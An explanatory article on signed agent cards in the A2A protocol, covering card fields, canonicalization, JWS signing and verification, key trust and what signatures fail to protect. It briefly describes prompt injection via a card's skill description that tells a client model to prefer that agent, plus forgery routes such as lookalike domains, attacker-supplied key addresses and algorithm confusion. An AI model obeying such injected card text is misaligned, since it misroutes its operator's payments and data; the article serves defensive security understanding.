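# Signed agent cards: verifying the identity of AI agents, and why a compromised agent still passes

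## What an agent card is and how one agent uses another's

An agent card is a small file that describes an AI agent to other AI agents. The organization that runs the agent publishes the card, which lists the agent's name, the jobs it can do, the network address where it accepts work and the login it requires. Agents in other companies fetch the card and use it to decide whether to send the agent a task. The publisher can also sign the card, so that anyone with the right key can check that it came from that publisher and that nobody has altered it since.

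The signature check covers only the card file. If an attacker takes control of the agent that the card describes, the card doesn't change and its signature stays valid, so partners that verify the card will still trust the agent. How useful signed cards are therefore depends on whether a company is at greater risk from strangers posing as its partners or from real partners whose agents have been compromised.

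### Why agents delegate to strangers

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model receives a request and some context, and picks an action, such as a database query. The program carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which picks the next action. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a working draft for an internet standard, adds one more kind of action, which is to look for another agent or tool that can supply what the task needs.

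An agent often turns to another agent because the data it needs sit in another company's systems. A supplier will not open its ledger to every customer's software, but it can offer an agent that answers questions about the ledger. In *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025) described a hiring manager's agent that asks specialized agents for candidates and later brings in another for background checks. In their terms, the client agent formulates the task and the remote agent acts on it. Without a common standard, engineers have to write custom code for every such pair. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) traces the protocol's origin to this problem.

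In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer uses a purchasing agent to handle incoming bills. Before the manufacturer pays an invoice, the purchasing agent must confirm with the supplier that the invoice is genuine, the amount is right and the bank account printed on it belongs to the supplier. The supplier runs an invoice agent at the domain invoices.example to answer these questions. The purchasing agent is the client agent, and the invoice agent is the remote agent. Neither company has written code for the other's systems. A wrong answer could lead the manufacturer to pay a bill it does not owe or send the payment to a thief.

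### The A2A protocol

Agent cards are part of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for finding and calling remote agents. Google released A2A on April 9, 2025, with more than 50 partner companies. On June 23, the project moved to the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects and promised to keep A2A vendor-neutral.

Version 0.3 of A2A added a field for signatures to the agent card at the end of July 2025. Surapaneni and Stephens (2025), in *Announcing a complete developer toolkit for scaling A2A agents on Google Cloud*, mentioned the feature only briefly, as "the ability to sign security cards". An exact procedure for producing and checking signatures came with version 1.0. Its text was frozen on March 12, 2026, according to Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*. In August 2026 the project moved again, within the Linux Foundation, to its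 Agentic AI Foundation. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) noted that the same foundation also houses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, while A2A connects independent agents to each other.

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) advertised signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". In the second part of the guide, Ghumare gives a narrower description, which is the accurate one. Signing protects the integrity of the card, but the client still has to decide separately whether to give work to the organization behind the key.

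It is hard to tell how widely companies use A2A. The Linux Foundation counted more than 150 supporting organizations in April 2026 and reported production use in supply chains, finance and insurance. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes a scan of 36.1 million internet domains that collected 310 cards. The scan could not find cards that companies exchange privately or keep in internal catalogs, so the count covers only publicly accessible cards.

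### What the card contains

A card is a JSON file, that is, plain text made up of labeled values. The supplier's card might look like this, in shortened form:

```json
{
  "name": "Invoice Agent",
  "description": "Checks invoices issued by Example Supplies.",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Example Supplies",
    "url": "https://invoices.example"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
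    "url": "https://invoices.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "check-invoice",
    "name": "Check an invoice",
    "description": "Confirms the number, amount and bank account.",
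    "tags": ["invoices", "payments"]
  }],
  "securitySchemes": {
    "customer-login": {
      "openIdConnectSecurityScheme": {
        "openIdConnectUrl": "https://login.invoices.example/.well-known/openid-configuration"
      }
    }
  },
  "signatures": [{
    "protected": "(encoded header)",
    "signature": "(encoded signature)"
  }]
}
```

Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines 14 fields for an agent card. Eight are required, and the signature is optional. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues marked the four fields containing natural language that a model on the client's side reads, and the last column of the table below follows their marking for those four.

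| Field | Required | Contents | Role on the client's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | yes | Name of the agent | Model reads it as text |
| `description` | yes | What the agent is for | Model reads it as text |
| `skills` | yes | List of abilities, with descriptions, tags and sample requests | Model reads it as text |
| `provider` | no | Organization and its website | Model reads it as text |
| `supportedInterfaces` | yes | Addresses that accept tasks, in order of preference | Directs network traffic |
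| `securitySchemes` | no | Login methods, some with login-server addresses | Directs login traffic |
| `securityRequirements` | no | Logins that a caller must satisfy | Software setting |
| `capabilities` | yes | Optional features, such as live updates | Software setting |
| `defaultInputModes` | yes | Data formats the agent accepts | Software setting |
| `defaultOutputModes` | yes | Data formats the agent returns | Software setting |
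| `version` | yes | Version of the agent | Software setting |
| `signatures` | no | Digital signatures over the card | Input to the signature check |
| `documentationUrl` | no | Link to documentation | Link |
| `iconUrl` | no | Link to an image | Link |

The table separates text from settings more sharply than cards do in practice. The specification also allows free-text descriptions inside `capabilities` and `securitySchemes`, and if a developer pastes the whole card into the model's prompt, the model reads those too.

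Changing a text field can alter which agent the model picks, while changing an address in `supportedInterfaces` can send every invoice to another server without affecting the model's choice.

### From the card to the result

The purchasing agent first needs to know where to find the card. A2A has no standard registry of agents. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* describes alternatives such as company catalogs, public marketplaces and addresses that a developer writes into the client's configuration. In the example, the manufacturer's staff entered invoices.example in the supplier's record when they signed the contract.

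The purchasing agent can work out the card's address from the domain name, since A2A reserves the path `/.well-known/agent-card.json` for it on every domain. Guides from before July 30, 2025 give the older filename, `agent.json`. Fetching the file normally requires no login. Ghumare points out that new clients couldn't discover an agent whose card required one.

Next, the client's software parses the file and copies the text fields into the model's context window, the text the model works from. This allows prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that the model treats as instructions. A language model receives both instructions and reference material as text and cannot reliably distinguish them. If a skill description contains an instruction to prefer this agent over all others, the model may therefore follow it.

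The model then compares the listed skills with the task. A2A describes skills with names, descriptions, tags and examples, which have no formal meaning that software could match automatically. As Ghumare observes, the client therefore has to use a model or a routing table that its developers maintain to choose an agent. Once the client has chosen, ordinary code goes down the list in `supportedInterfaces` until it finds a connection type it supports.

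The client looks up the accepted login methods in `securitySchemes`. It obtains the credential outside A2A, for instance from the supplier's login server, and attaches it to every request. The remote agent's server must check it each time. Some agents offer a fuller card to clients that have logged in. Under the specification, those clients should use the fuller card instead of the public one for the rest of the session.

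The purchasing agent sends a message with the invoice number, amount and bank account to `https://invoices.example/a2a/message:send`. The server usually returns a task, which is a record with its own identifier and a state such as "working", "completed" or "failed". By default, the call stays open until the task ends or the remote agent needs something else, such as a missing order number or further authorization. For longer jobs, the purchasing agent can check the state at intervals, keep a connection open for live updates, or give the server an address for notifications.

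The invoice agent returns its result as an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task. In the example, the artifact is a short data record that confirms the invoice, and the purchasing agent then releases the payment. The purchasing agent doesn't see how the invoice agent reached its answer, because A2A is designed so that agents can work together without revealing their models, tools, memory or internal instructions. This suits companies that want to keep their systems private, but the manufacturer has little to judge the invoice agent by except its card and its answers.

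### Keys, signatures and TLS

Checking a card takes several standard cryptographic tools. One is a hash, a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a very different fingerprint, and if the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely, because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it.

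To make a digital signature, the owner computes the hash of a file and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the file. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but the check does not show who signed it.

A certificate is a statement, signed by an organization called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular name, usually a domain. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities whose signatures they accept.

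TLS is the protocol behind addresses that begin with "https". When a client connects, the server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. Both sides then encrypt everything they send, so someone intercepting the traffic cannot read it or change it unnoticed. The A2A specification requires encryption for agents in production but only recommends that clients validate the server's certificate. A client that skips validation may have an encrypted connection to an impostor.

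By validating the certificate, the purchasing agent confirms that it has reached a server entitled to the name invoices.example, but the certificate does not identify an agent. Several agents can share one address and one certificate. A2A supports this with an optional `tenant` value, which the server uses to route each request to the right agent. An ordinary certificate also does not establish a company's identity. The certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, and a fraudster who registers a similar-looking domain can pass that check.

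TLS also protects the card only in transit. If the purchasing agent gets the card from a catalog, TLS authenticates the catalog's server, and the manufacturer has to trust the catalog's operator that the supplier wrote the card. Even a card that comes directly from invoices.example may list an address on another domain, and TLS will secure the connection to that domain too. A signature is part of the card, so it stays with the card when it passes through a catalog or cache.

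## How a card is signed and how the signature is checked

A digital signature applies to one exact sequence of bytes, but software can write the same agent card in many ways. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* therefore has the publisher turn the card into a single standard string of text and sign that string. The client later rebuilds the string from the card it received and checks the signature against it.

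A2A signs cards with JSON Web Signature (JWS), an internet standard published in 2015 as RFC 7515. A JWS has a header with technical details such as the algorithm, a payload, which is the signed content, and the signature. Usually all three are sent together, and the recipient checks the payload exactly as it arrived. In A2A, each entry in the card's `signatures` field holds only a header and a signature, so the client has to reconstruct the payload from the rest of the card. This keeps the card readable as ordinary JSON, but the check works only if the client reconstructs the payload exactly.

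### Why the card needs a canonical form

JSON does not fix the order of fields or the spacing between them, and it allows the same number or character to be written in several ways. Swapping the order of a card's name and version fields does not change what the card means to a program, but it changes the bytes and therefore the hash, so the original signature fails.

Cards often go through this kind of rewriting. A catalog may parse a card, store its values in a database and write out new JSON when a client requests the card. A client that connects over gRPC, one of A2A's three standard connection types, can receive an extended card in a binary format that contains no JSON text. According to comments in the code of *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a library that connects other software to A2A, common JSON tools for Rust and Python also order fields differently, so signatures made with one would fail when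 checked with the other.

A2A uses the *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020), also known as RFC 8785, which defines one fixed way to write any JSON document so that every program that hashes or signs it starts from the same bytes. The scheme sorts the fields of each object by name, removes the spacing between them and prescribes one notation for numbers and text. For example, a program must write zero as `0`, not `0.0`, and must not replace the ß in "Straße" with an escape code, as Trusted Shops' *test vectors* for an unrelated protocol show. Lists keep their order, including the list of addresses in `supportedInterfaces`.

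### Which fields go into the string

The scheme specifies how to write the fields but not which fields to include in the string. A2A needs extra rules for that because its master definition uses Protocol Buffers, a Google format for describing data structures. In that format, a program often cannot tell whether the publisher left a field out or set it to its default value, such as an empty list. One program may therefore write `"extensions": []` where another omits the field.

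The specification therefore sorts fields by how the master definition marks them:

- A required field always stays in, even if it is empty.
- A field with the keyword `optional` stays in if the publisher set it, even to its default value, and drops out otherwise.
- Any other field drops out when it holds its default value.

The publisher also removes the `signatures` field, since a signature cannot be part of the text from which software computes it.

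The supplier's card from the earlier example, shortened further here, shows the effect. A real card would also need the other required fields.

```json
{
  "name": "Invoice Agent",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://invoices.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": {
    "streaming": false,
    "extensions": []
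  }
}
```

The empty `extensions` list drops out. The value `"streaming": false` stays, because the field has the `optional` keyword and the supplier set it explicitly. After sorting and removing the spacing, the supplier has this canonical string, all on one line:

```
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"name":"Invoice Agent","supportedInterfaces":[{"protocolBinding":"HTTP+JSON","protocolVersion":"1.0","url":"https://invoices.example/a2a"}],"version":"2.1.0"}
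```

### The header and the signature

Next, the supplier writes the protected header, a small JSON object that the signature will cover along with the card:

```json
{"alg":"ES256","typ":"JOSE","kid":"key-1","jku":"https://invoices.example/jwks.json"}
```

`alg` names the signing algorithm, and `kid` identifies which key the supplier signed with. `typ` gives the type of object. The specification recommends setting it to "JOSE", the name of the family of standards that includes JWS. `jku` is optional and gives the web address of a file with the supplier's public keys.

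The supplier then encodes the header and the canonical card in base64url. This encoding writes any three bytes as four characters, using only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, so that the text passes through web software unchanged. It hides nothing, since anyone can decode it. A period joins the two parts into the signing input:

```
base64url(header) + "." + base64url(canonical card)
```

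The signing input for the supplier's card begins as follows. The header comes before the period, and the text after it comes from the card and continues beyond the characters shown.

```
eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiIsInR5cCI6IkpPU0UiLCJraWQiOiJrZXktMSIsImprdSI6Imh0dHBzOi8vaW52b2ljZXMuZXhhbXBsZS9qd2tzLmpzb24ifQ.eyJjYXBhYmlsaXRpZXMi...
```

The supplier's software hashes this text and signs the hash with the private key. With ES256, the signature is 64 bytes long. The software encodes the signature in base64url too, and adds an entry to the card with the encoded header under `protected` and the encoded signature under `signature`. The header needs no canonical form, because the client uses the encoded header exactly as it appears on the card.

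A developer has to sign a card after all its other values are set. *Card Signing*, a manual page for the agent-building framework AG2, explains that the framework's server software sets some values under `capabilities` itself, for example when the developer has configured an extended card. If the developer signed the card before that, the signature no longer matches, and AG2 stops with an error instead of publishing a card that every careful client would reject.

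### What happens when one character changes

Suppose an attacker controls the catalog from which the manufacturer gets the card. The attacker registers the domain lnvoices.example, with a lowercase L in place of the first letter, and changes the endpoint address in the card to match. In the encoded card, too, only one character changes:

```
original:  ...aHR0cHM6Ly9pbnZvaWNlcy5l...
altered:   ...aHR0cHM6Ly9sbnZvaWNlcy5l...
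```

If the signing input changes, its hash changes completely, and the old signature does not fit the new hash. ES256 shows why. It works with points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying a point by a number is fast, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover the number from the result.

Let *G* be a fixed, public starting point and *n* the number of different points that its multiples produce. The private key is a secret number *d*, and the public key is the point *Q* = *d*·*G*. To sign a text with the hash *e*, the supplier's software picks a fresh secret number *k* and computes two numbers, with all arithmetic modulo *n*:

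```
r = x-coordinate of k·G
s = (e + r·d) / k
```

The pair (*r*, *s*) is the signature. The client knows *e*, *r*, *s*, *G* and *Q*, but neither *d* nor *k*. It computes the point

```
R = (e/s)·G + (r/s)·Q
```

and accepts the signature if the x-coordinate of *R* equals *r*. For an unaltered card this works, because replacing *Q* with *d*·*G* gives *R* = ((*e* + *r*·*d*)/*s*)·*G*, which is *k*·*G* again. The altered card has a different hash *e′*, so the client arrives at *k*·*G* + ((*e′* − *e*)/*s*)·*G*. That is a different point, and the chance that its x-coordinate still matches *r* is negligible. The attacker could only repair the signature by calculating a new *s*, which requires the private key.

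One test in the code of *car-a2a 0.6.0* signs a card, replaces the description with "TAMPERED" and confirms that verification fails. Another test writes a signed card out as JSON, reads it back and confirms that verification still succeeds.

### The client's check

Under the specification, a client that verifies a card must carry out six steps:

1. Take a signature from the `signatures` field.
2. Get the public key, either through `kid` and `jku` or from a store of trusted keys.
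3. Remove properties with default values from the card.
4. Remove the `signatures` field.
5. Put the remaining JSON into canonical form.
6. Verify the signature against the result.

The signature check works with any key, including one an attacker supplies, so the result means little until the client has decided whose key to accept.

The six steps also leave out a precaution about the algorithm. The client reads `alg` from the card before it knows whether the card is genuine. Some JWS algorithms, such as HS256, use a single shared secret both to make and to check signatures. A careless client that finds "HS256" in the header might use the supplier's public key as the shared secret. Because the public key is not secret, an attacker can use it in the same way to produce a signature that this client accepts. Programmers call this an algorithm confusion attack.

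To prevent this, the client's developer fixes the list of permitted algorithms in advance. *feat* (sokoliva, 2025) added signing and verification to A2A's official Python software development kit (SDK), a ready-made library for programmers. Google's automated code reviewer flagged that the draft had no such list. In the version that AG2 documents, the developer supplies the list, and AG2 advises against ever widening it to include whatever algorithm the card names. The verification function in *car-a2a 0.6.0* takes no list from its caller and uses the algorithm named on the card. Whether an attacker could exploit that depends on how the underlying cryptographic library treats a key of the wrong type.

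When a check fails, the two libraries report the causes in different detail:

| Situation | Message in AG2 | Error in *car-a2a 0.6.0* |
|---|---|---|
| The card has no signature | "AgentCard has no signatures to verify" | `Unsigned` |
| Someone altered the card after signing | "No valid signature found" | `BadSignature` |
| The client has the wrong key | "No valid signature found" | `BadSignature` |
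| The client does not permit the algorithm | "No valid signature found" | None, as there is no list |
| Every signature has an unreadable header | No separate message listed | `MalformedSignatureHeader` |
| The key lookup fails | The lookup's own error | None, as the caller supplies the key |

Neither library can distinguish an altered card from a wrong key. In both cases the client calculates a point that doesn't match, and it cannot work out the cause from that point. Staff at the manufacturer therefore cannot tell from the error message whether someone has attacked them or the supplier has changed its key without notice. AG2 recommends stopping in either case, since trying again will not help.

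### Optional for both sides

The A2A specification uses capitalized words with fixed meanings that are common in internet standards. MUST marks an obligation, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks a free choice. The specification states that "Agent Cards MAY be digitally signed" and that "Clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting an Agent Card". A supplier that never signs its card therefore complies with A2A, as does a manufacturer that has a good reason not to check signatures.

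The requirements apply only to those who choose to use signatures. A publisher that signs a card must put it into canonical form. A client that verifies a signature must follow the six steps and must not use expired or revoked keys. Fetching keys over HTTPS is recommended, and keeping a store of trusted keys is optional.

The software follows the same pattern. In the Python SDK, sokoliva made the signature check an optional setting of the function that fetches a card. Ghumare describes similar building blocks in the JavaScript SDK, which reached version 1.0 on July 22, 2026, four months after the specification's text was final. In AG2, a developer has to turn on signing and checking separately, and both need a software package that AG2's ordinary A2A installation does not include.

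If the manufacturer's developers never turn the check on, the purchasing agent accepts any card, whether it is signed, unsigned or has a broken signature. Once they turn it on in AG2, the agent rejects unsigned cards as well as cards with broken signatures, so an attacker cannot avoid the check by deleting the signature.

### When two correct-looking programs disagree

The client and publisher each build the canonical string separately, so a small difference between their programs looks the same as tampering. One Go verification library had this problem. It copied each card into a fixed internal structure and wrote out every field, including those the publisher had never set. Its canonical strings therefore contained `"protocolVersion":""` even when the card had no such field. The official Python SDK omits such empty fields, so the Go library computed a different hash and rejected correctly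 signed, unaltered cards.

The same library also wrote `"capabilities":{}` for agents without optional features, but here the fault is less clear. Version 1.0 marks `capabilities` as required, and required fields stay in even when they are empty. The Go library appears to have followed the final text more closely here than the Python SDK did.

The Python SDK had its own fault. Its cleaning function removed every value that Python treats as false, including zero and `false` as well as empty text. *fix(core): preserve legitimate falsy values in _clean_empty* (cchinchilla-dev, 2026) pointed out that a card with `"streaming": false` lost that field when it was converted to its canonical string. The signature would still have passed between two Python programs, because both removed the field, but a program that followed the specification would have rejected it. The fault also weakened the protection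 slightly, because an attacker could have deleted `"streaming": false` from a card without changing its canonical string or breaking the signature.

The correction by cchinchilla-dev went into release 0.3.24 of the SDK on February 20, 2026. The function now keeps zero and `false`, but it still removes all empty text, lists and objects, even when the field is required. The specification's detailed rules list the exceptions for required fields, but its step-by-step instructions for signing and checking only mention removing "properties with default values", so a developer who follows only those instructions will remove too much.

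Future versions of A2A could cause similar failures. The specification advises clients to ignore fields they don't recognize, so that old clients can work with new cards. If an old client discards a new field before it builds the canonical string, the string will lack part of the signed text and the check will fail. A client may also reject a card because it doesn't accept the signing algorithm. The specification gives ES256 and RS256 as examples but makes no algorithm mandatory, and the agent software Bernstein signs its card with Ed25519. A client that permits only ES256 would reject that card.

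These failures block genuine partners, but only the deleted `false` also lets forgeries through. The others still matter for security, because a company whose invoices stop going through when an empty field is missing has a strong reason to switch the check off.

### New keys, stored cards and extended cards

Suppliers sometimes replace their keys, and clients don't all learn of a new key at the same time. The specification therefore allows several signatures on one card, so the supplier can sign with both the old and the new key during the changeover. Since the `signatures` field is not part of the signed text, both signatures cover the same canonical card, and adding one does not invalidate the other. In AG2, a card passes if at least one signature is valid, so clients that trust either key keep working. When all clients have the new key, the supplier removes the old signature.

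The verification loop in *car-a2a 0.6.0* skips a signature with an unreadable header and tries the next one, so a single damaged entry cannot block the card. However, because one valid signature is enough, someone who has stolen the old key can sign a false card, and clients that still accept that key will accept the card, however well the supplier protects the new key.

Clients also store cards to avoid fetching the same file before every task. AG2 checks a card loaded from a disk or a catalog when the client connects, just as it checks a freshly fetched one. This check detects changes to the stored file, but not whether the publisher has since issued a newer card.

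An extended card, the fuller version for logged-in clients, has different content and so needs its own signature. AG2 verifies this signature before the extended card replaces the public one. If a server offers different extended cards to different clients, it cannot prepare all the signatures in advance. AG2 lets developers adapt a card to each request and signs the adapted card on the spot.

Signing on the spot requires the server to have constant access to the private key or to a service that signs for it. AG2 advises keeping the key out of the serving program where possible, for example in a key management service that makes signatures without releasing the key. This stops an intruder from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the server can probably still use the service to sign a card.

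### What the mathematics guarantees

Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new card. Cryptographers call this property existential unforgeability and define it through a contest. The attacker knows the public key and can have the publisher sign any number of cards with any content. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a card that the publisher has not signed. A signature scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. For ES256, the best known attack with ordinary computers takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, far more than all existing computers together could perform.

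Anyone can turn a card's valid ES256 signature into a second valid one without the private key. If (*r*, *s*) is valid, then so is (*r*, *n* − *s*), because the client arrives at a point with the same x-coordinate. The second signature works only for the card that the publisher signed, not for a new card, so it does no harm to the check, but software should not use the signature as a unique label for a card.

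The guarantee also rests on several conditions:

- **The underlying problem is hard.** Nobody has proved that working backwards from *Q* to *d* is infeasible. Confidence comes from decades of failed attempts, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could do it, for ES256 as well as for RS256.
- **The publisher alone controls the private key.** With HS256, every client that can check a signature can also make one, so the guarantee fails against other clients. The developers of *car-a2a 0.6.0* offer HS256 mainly for tests and recommend key pairs for real use.
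- **The signing software never repeats *k*.** If it uses the same *k* for two cards with the hashes *e*₁ and *e*₂, anyone can calculate *k* = (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂) from the two signatures, and then the private key *d* = (*s*₁·*k* − *e*₁)/*r*.
- **Different cards have different canonical strings.** The signature protects the string, so it cannot protect a distinction that the software erases before signing, as the Python SDK did with `false`.

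### What the signature covers

The signature covers the canonical card and the protected header. Most of what determines how an agent behaves is in neither of them.

| Item | Does the signature cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description, provider and skills | Yes | Part of the canonical card |
| Addresses for tasks, and their order | Yes | Part of the canonical card |
| Login methods and login-server addresses | Yes | Part of the canonical card |
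| Algorithm, key identifier and key address | Yes | Part of the protected header |
| Other signatures on the card | No | The publisher removes the field before signing |
| Unprotected header, an optional part of each signature entry | No | Not part of the signing input |
| Documents and login settings behind a link | No | The card contains only the address |
| Messages and tasks | No | Client and agent exchange them later |
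| Results | No | The agent produces them later |
| Model, instructions, tools and memory | No | The card does not contain them |
| Time of signing and expiry date | No | The specification has no field for either |

When the purchasing agent asks about an invoice, neither its message nor the answer carries the card's signature, so only TLS protects them in transit. The supplier can also replace the model behind the invoice agent, rewrite its instructions or connect it to another database without changing the card.

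Because the signature has no date, a card that the supplier signed a year ago still passes as long as the client accepts the key. An attacker can hand out an old card with an address that the supplier has since given up. The attacker cannot raise the card's version number, because it is part of the signed text. But a client can detect the old number only if it has stored a newer one.

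## Whose key it is, and which impersonations a signature prevents

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed the card, but it does not connect that key to the supplier. Anyone can make a key pair in seconds. A thief can copy the supplier's card, put a different address into it and sign the result with a new key. The header of the forged signature might look like this:

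```json
{"alg":"ES256","typ":"JOSE","kid":"key-1","jku":"https://lnvoices.example/jwks.json"}
```

The `jku` address leads to a key file on the thief's server. A client that follows it without question downloads the thief's public key, uses it to check the thief's signature and finds that they match. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* does not specify which `jku` addresses clients should accept. It states that signatures show that a card "originates from the claimed provider", but this is true only if the client has another reason to believe the key is the provider's.

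The client must decide this before it fetches the key file. If it follows any address in a stranger's card, the stranger can choose where the client sends requests, for example to a server inside the manufacturer's own network.

*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* uses the term "trust policy" for the rules that determine whose signatures a client accepts. Some software reports the policy's result separately from whether the signature is correct. In JACS's *A2A Quickstart*, a guide to a signing tool for agents, a check can return `valid: true` with `trust.allowed: false`, which means the signature is correct but the client's policy doesn't accept the signer.

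Every such policy starts from a trust anchor, which is a key, certificate authority or registry that the client accepts without further proof and uses to judge other keys.

### What an identity can refer to

A domain is the easiest thing to identify, because software can test who controls it. For example, it can ask someone who claims to control invoices.example to place a certain file on the domain's server. An organization is harder to identify. Example Supplies is a company with a legal name and people who can sign contracts, so someone has to examine documents or already know those people to connect a key to it. The card's `provider` field doesn't help, since the publisher can type any name into it.

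Within a company, an identity can also refer to a deployed program, such as the invoice agent as opposed to the payroll agent in the same data center. The supplier may run fifty copies, or instances, of the invoice agent at once to handle the load. An A2A card describes the agent as a whole, so all fifty instances share one card.

When the manufacturer wants an invoice confirmed, it rarely matters which copy of the agent answers, but in other settings it does. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that hundreds of instances can present the same credential. If agents vote or rate each other, a single operator can then pass for hundreds of participants. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. An agent in a chain of delegated tasks can also present another agent's identity, unless each credential works for only one instance.

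### Keys on the supplier's own domain

The supplier can publish its public keys in a file on its own domain and give the file's address in `jku`. Bernstein similarly serves the card at `/.well-known/agent.json` and the keys at `/.well-known/agent.json/keys` on the same host. The manufacturer's client accepts a key only if it comes from the domain that staff entered in the supplier's record. The two companies don't have to exchange keys beforehand, and the supplier can add a new key by editing the file.

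This arrangement doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over the domain. Suppose an attacker gets into the account where the supplier manages invoices.example and points the domain to another server. The attacker then publishes a new card there, with a new key and a matching signature. TLS doesn't help, because certificate authorities issue ordinary certificates to whoever controls the domain. Every check passes because the card and the key used to verify it both come from the attacker's server.

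A signature therefore adds little to TLS when the client fetches the card directly from the domain that the key belongs to. It adds more when the card comes from somewhere else. If the manufacturer gets the card from a catalog and the key from invoices.example, an intruder in the catalog would also have to break into the supplier's domain to forge the card.

Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof* describes a variant that puts the key in DNS, the directory in which computers look up domain names. The DNS entry contains the agent's address and a 32-byte public key, and the server at that address must prove it holds the matching private key. This prevents impersonation by someone who can only divert the domain's traffic to another server. It does not protect against the thief in the example, who can edit the DNS entry and replace the key.

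Withdrawing a key takes longer than adding one. The A2A specification does not define a way to announce that a key has been revoked. With a key file, the supplier deletes the key, but each client keeps accepting it until it next downloads the file. If clients download the file once a day, a thief can use a stolen key for up to a day after the supplier deletes it. More frequent downloads shorten that time but make the client more dependent on the supplier's server. When the server is down, the client must either stop sending invoices or rely on an old copy of the file.

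### Pinned keys

The manufacturer can also get the supplier's public key when the two sign their contract, store it in the client and accept no other key for this supplier. Programmers call this pinning. The sample code in AG2's manual pins a key with a lookup function that always returns that key, whatever `kid` and `jku` the card contains.

Pinning still works after a domain takeover, because a thief who controls invoices.example can publish any card there but cannot sign it with the pinned key. For an agent that confirms bank accounts, this protection is a good reason to accept the extra work of pinning.

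The work grows with the number of partners. If a hundred suppliers each have a hundred customers, they need 10,000 key handovers, and a supplier that replaces its key has to reach all its customers. Fraudsters who already write to customers in a supplier's name to announce a new bank account could announce a new key in the same letter. The manufacturer can insist that the supplier sign the announcement with the old key. That is enough for a routine replacement, but if a thief has the old key, staff have to call the supplier on a number they already had.

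Some clients avoid the handover by storing whatever key they see on first contact, which is called trust on first use. They warn if the key later changes, but if the first card was a forgery, the client has stored the forger's key. JACS has a function that takes an agent's card and adds the agent to the local trust store. The developer has to be sure the card is genuine before calling the function.

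### Certificate chains

With certificates, the manufacturer can trust one authority instead of storing a key for every supplier. The supplier includes its certificates in `x5c`, a standard field in the JWS signature's header. The first certificate connects the signing key to a name. The authority that issued it may have a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root certificate that the client already has.

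The client checks each signature in the chain, the validity dates and whether an authority has revoked any certificates. It must then compare the name in the first certificate with the name of the supplier it expects. If it skips this step, any other customer of the same authority can sign a card in the supplier's name.

How reliable the name is depends on how the authority checks it. An authority that only tests control of the domain will also issue a certificate to someone who has taken the domain over. One that examines company documents can vouch for the organization. The supplier can also run its own authority, but its partners then need a reason to accept it. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) lists three options for agents from different organizations: both can trust a shared root, one can explicitly accept the other's authority, or both can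 use a public authority. The paper discusses templates, the certified descriptions from which a company starts short-lived agents, but the same options apply to agent cards.

Some certificates allow their holder to issue further certificates. An agent with such a certificate could create other agents that the authority never examined but whose certificate chains would still pass verification. Under Trujillo's rules, clients must therefore refuse an agent's certificate unless it expressly forbids its holder to issue others.

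Certificate authorities announce revocations by publishing signed lists of withdrawn certificates, called certificate revocation lists (CRLs), or by answering queries about a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). An attacker with a stolen key may try to block the client from getting this information. If the client can't reach the list, Trujillo requires it to refuse the certificate. The attacker then gains nothing from the block, but an outage at the authority stops business for every client that follows the rule.

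Revocation is less urgent when certificates expire quickly. In Trujillo's example, one agent's certificate lasts an hour and the certificate of an agent it starts lasts 15 minutes, so a stolen key soon becomes useless even if nobody reports the theft.

### Registries and decentralized identifiers

A registry can combine a catalog of agents with a check of who runs them. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposes a directory in which an agent's operator registers as follows:

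1. The operator submits the agent's name and capabilities, together with a certificate signing request that contains its public key.
2. A registration authority checks the identity and the other information against the registry's rules, using software or human reviewers.
3. If the check succeeds, the registration authority obtains a certificate for the agent from a certificate authority.
4. It stores the certificate and the agent's details in the registry and confirms the registration.

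The operator has to renew the registration before it expires. If someone steals the key, the registry can remove or flag the entry, and the certificate authority can revoke the certificate through a CRL or OCSP.

The value of the certificate depends on the second step. *A Survey of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes the central registry for MCP, which authenticates publishers through GitHub, a website for sharing code. This links an entry to a GitHub account, but the account's owner may not be the company named in the entry. The manufacturer therefore has to find out what each catalog's operator checks.

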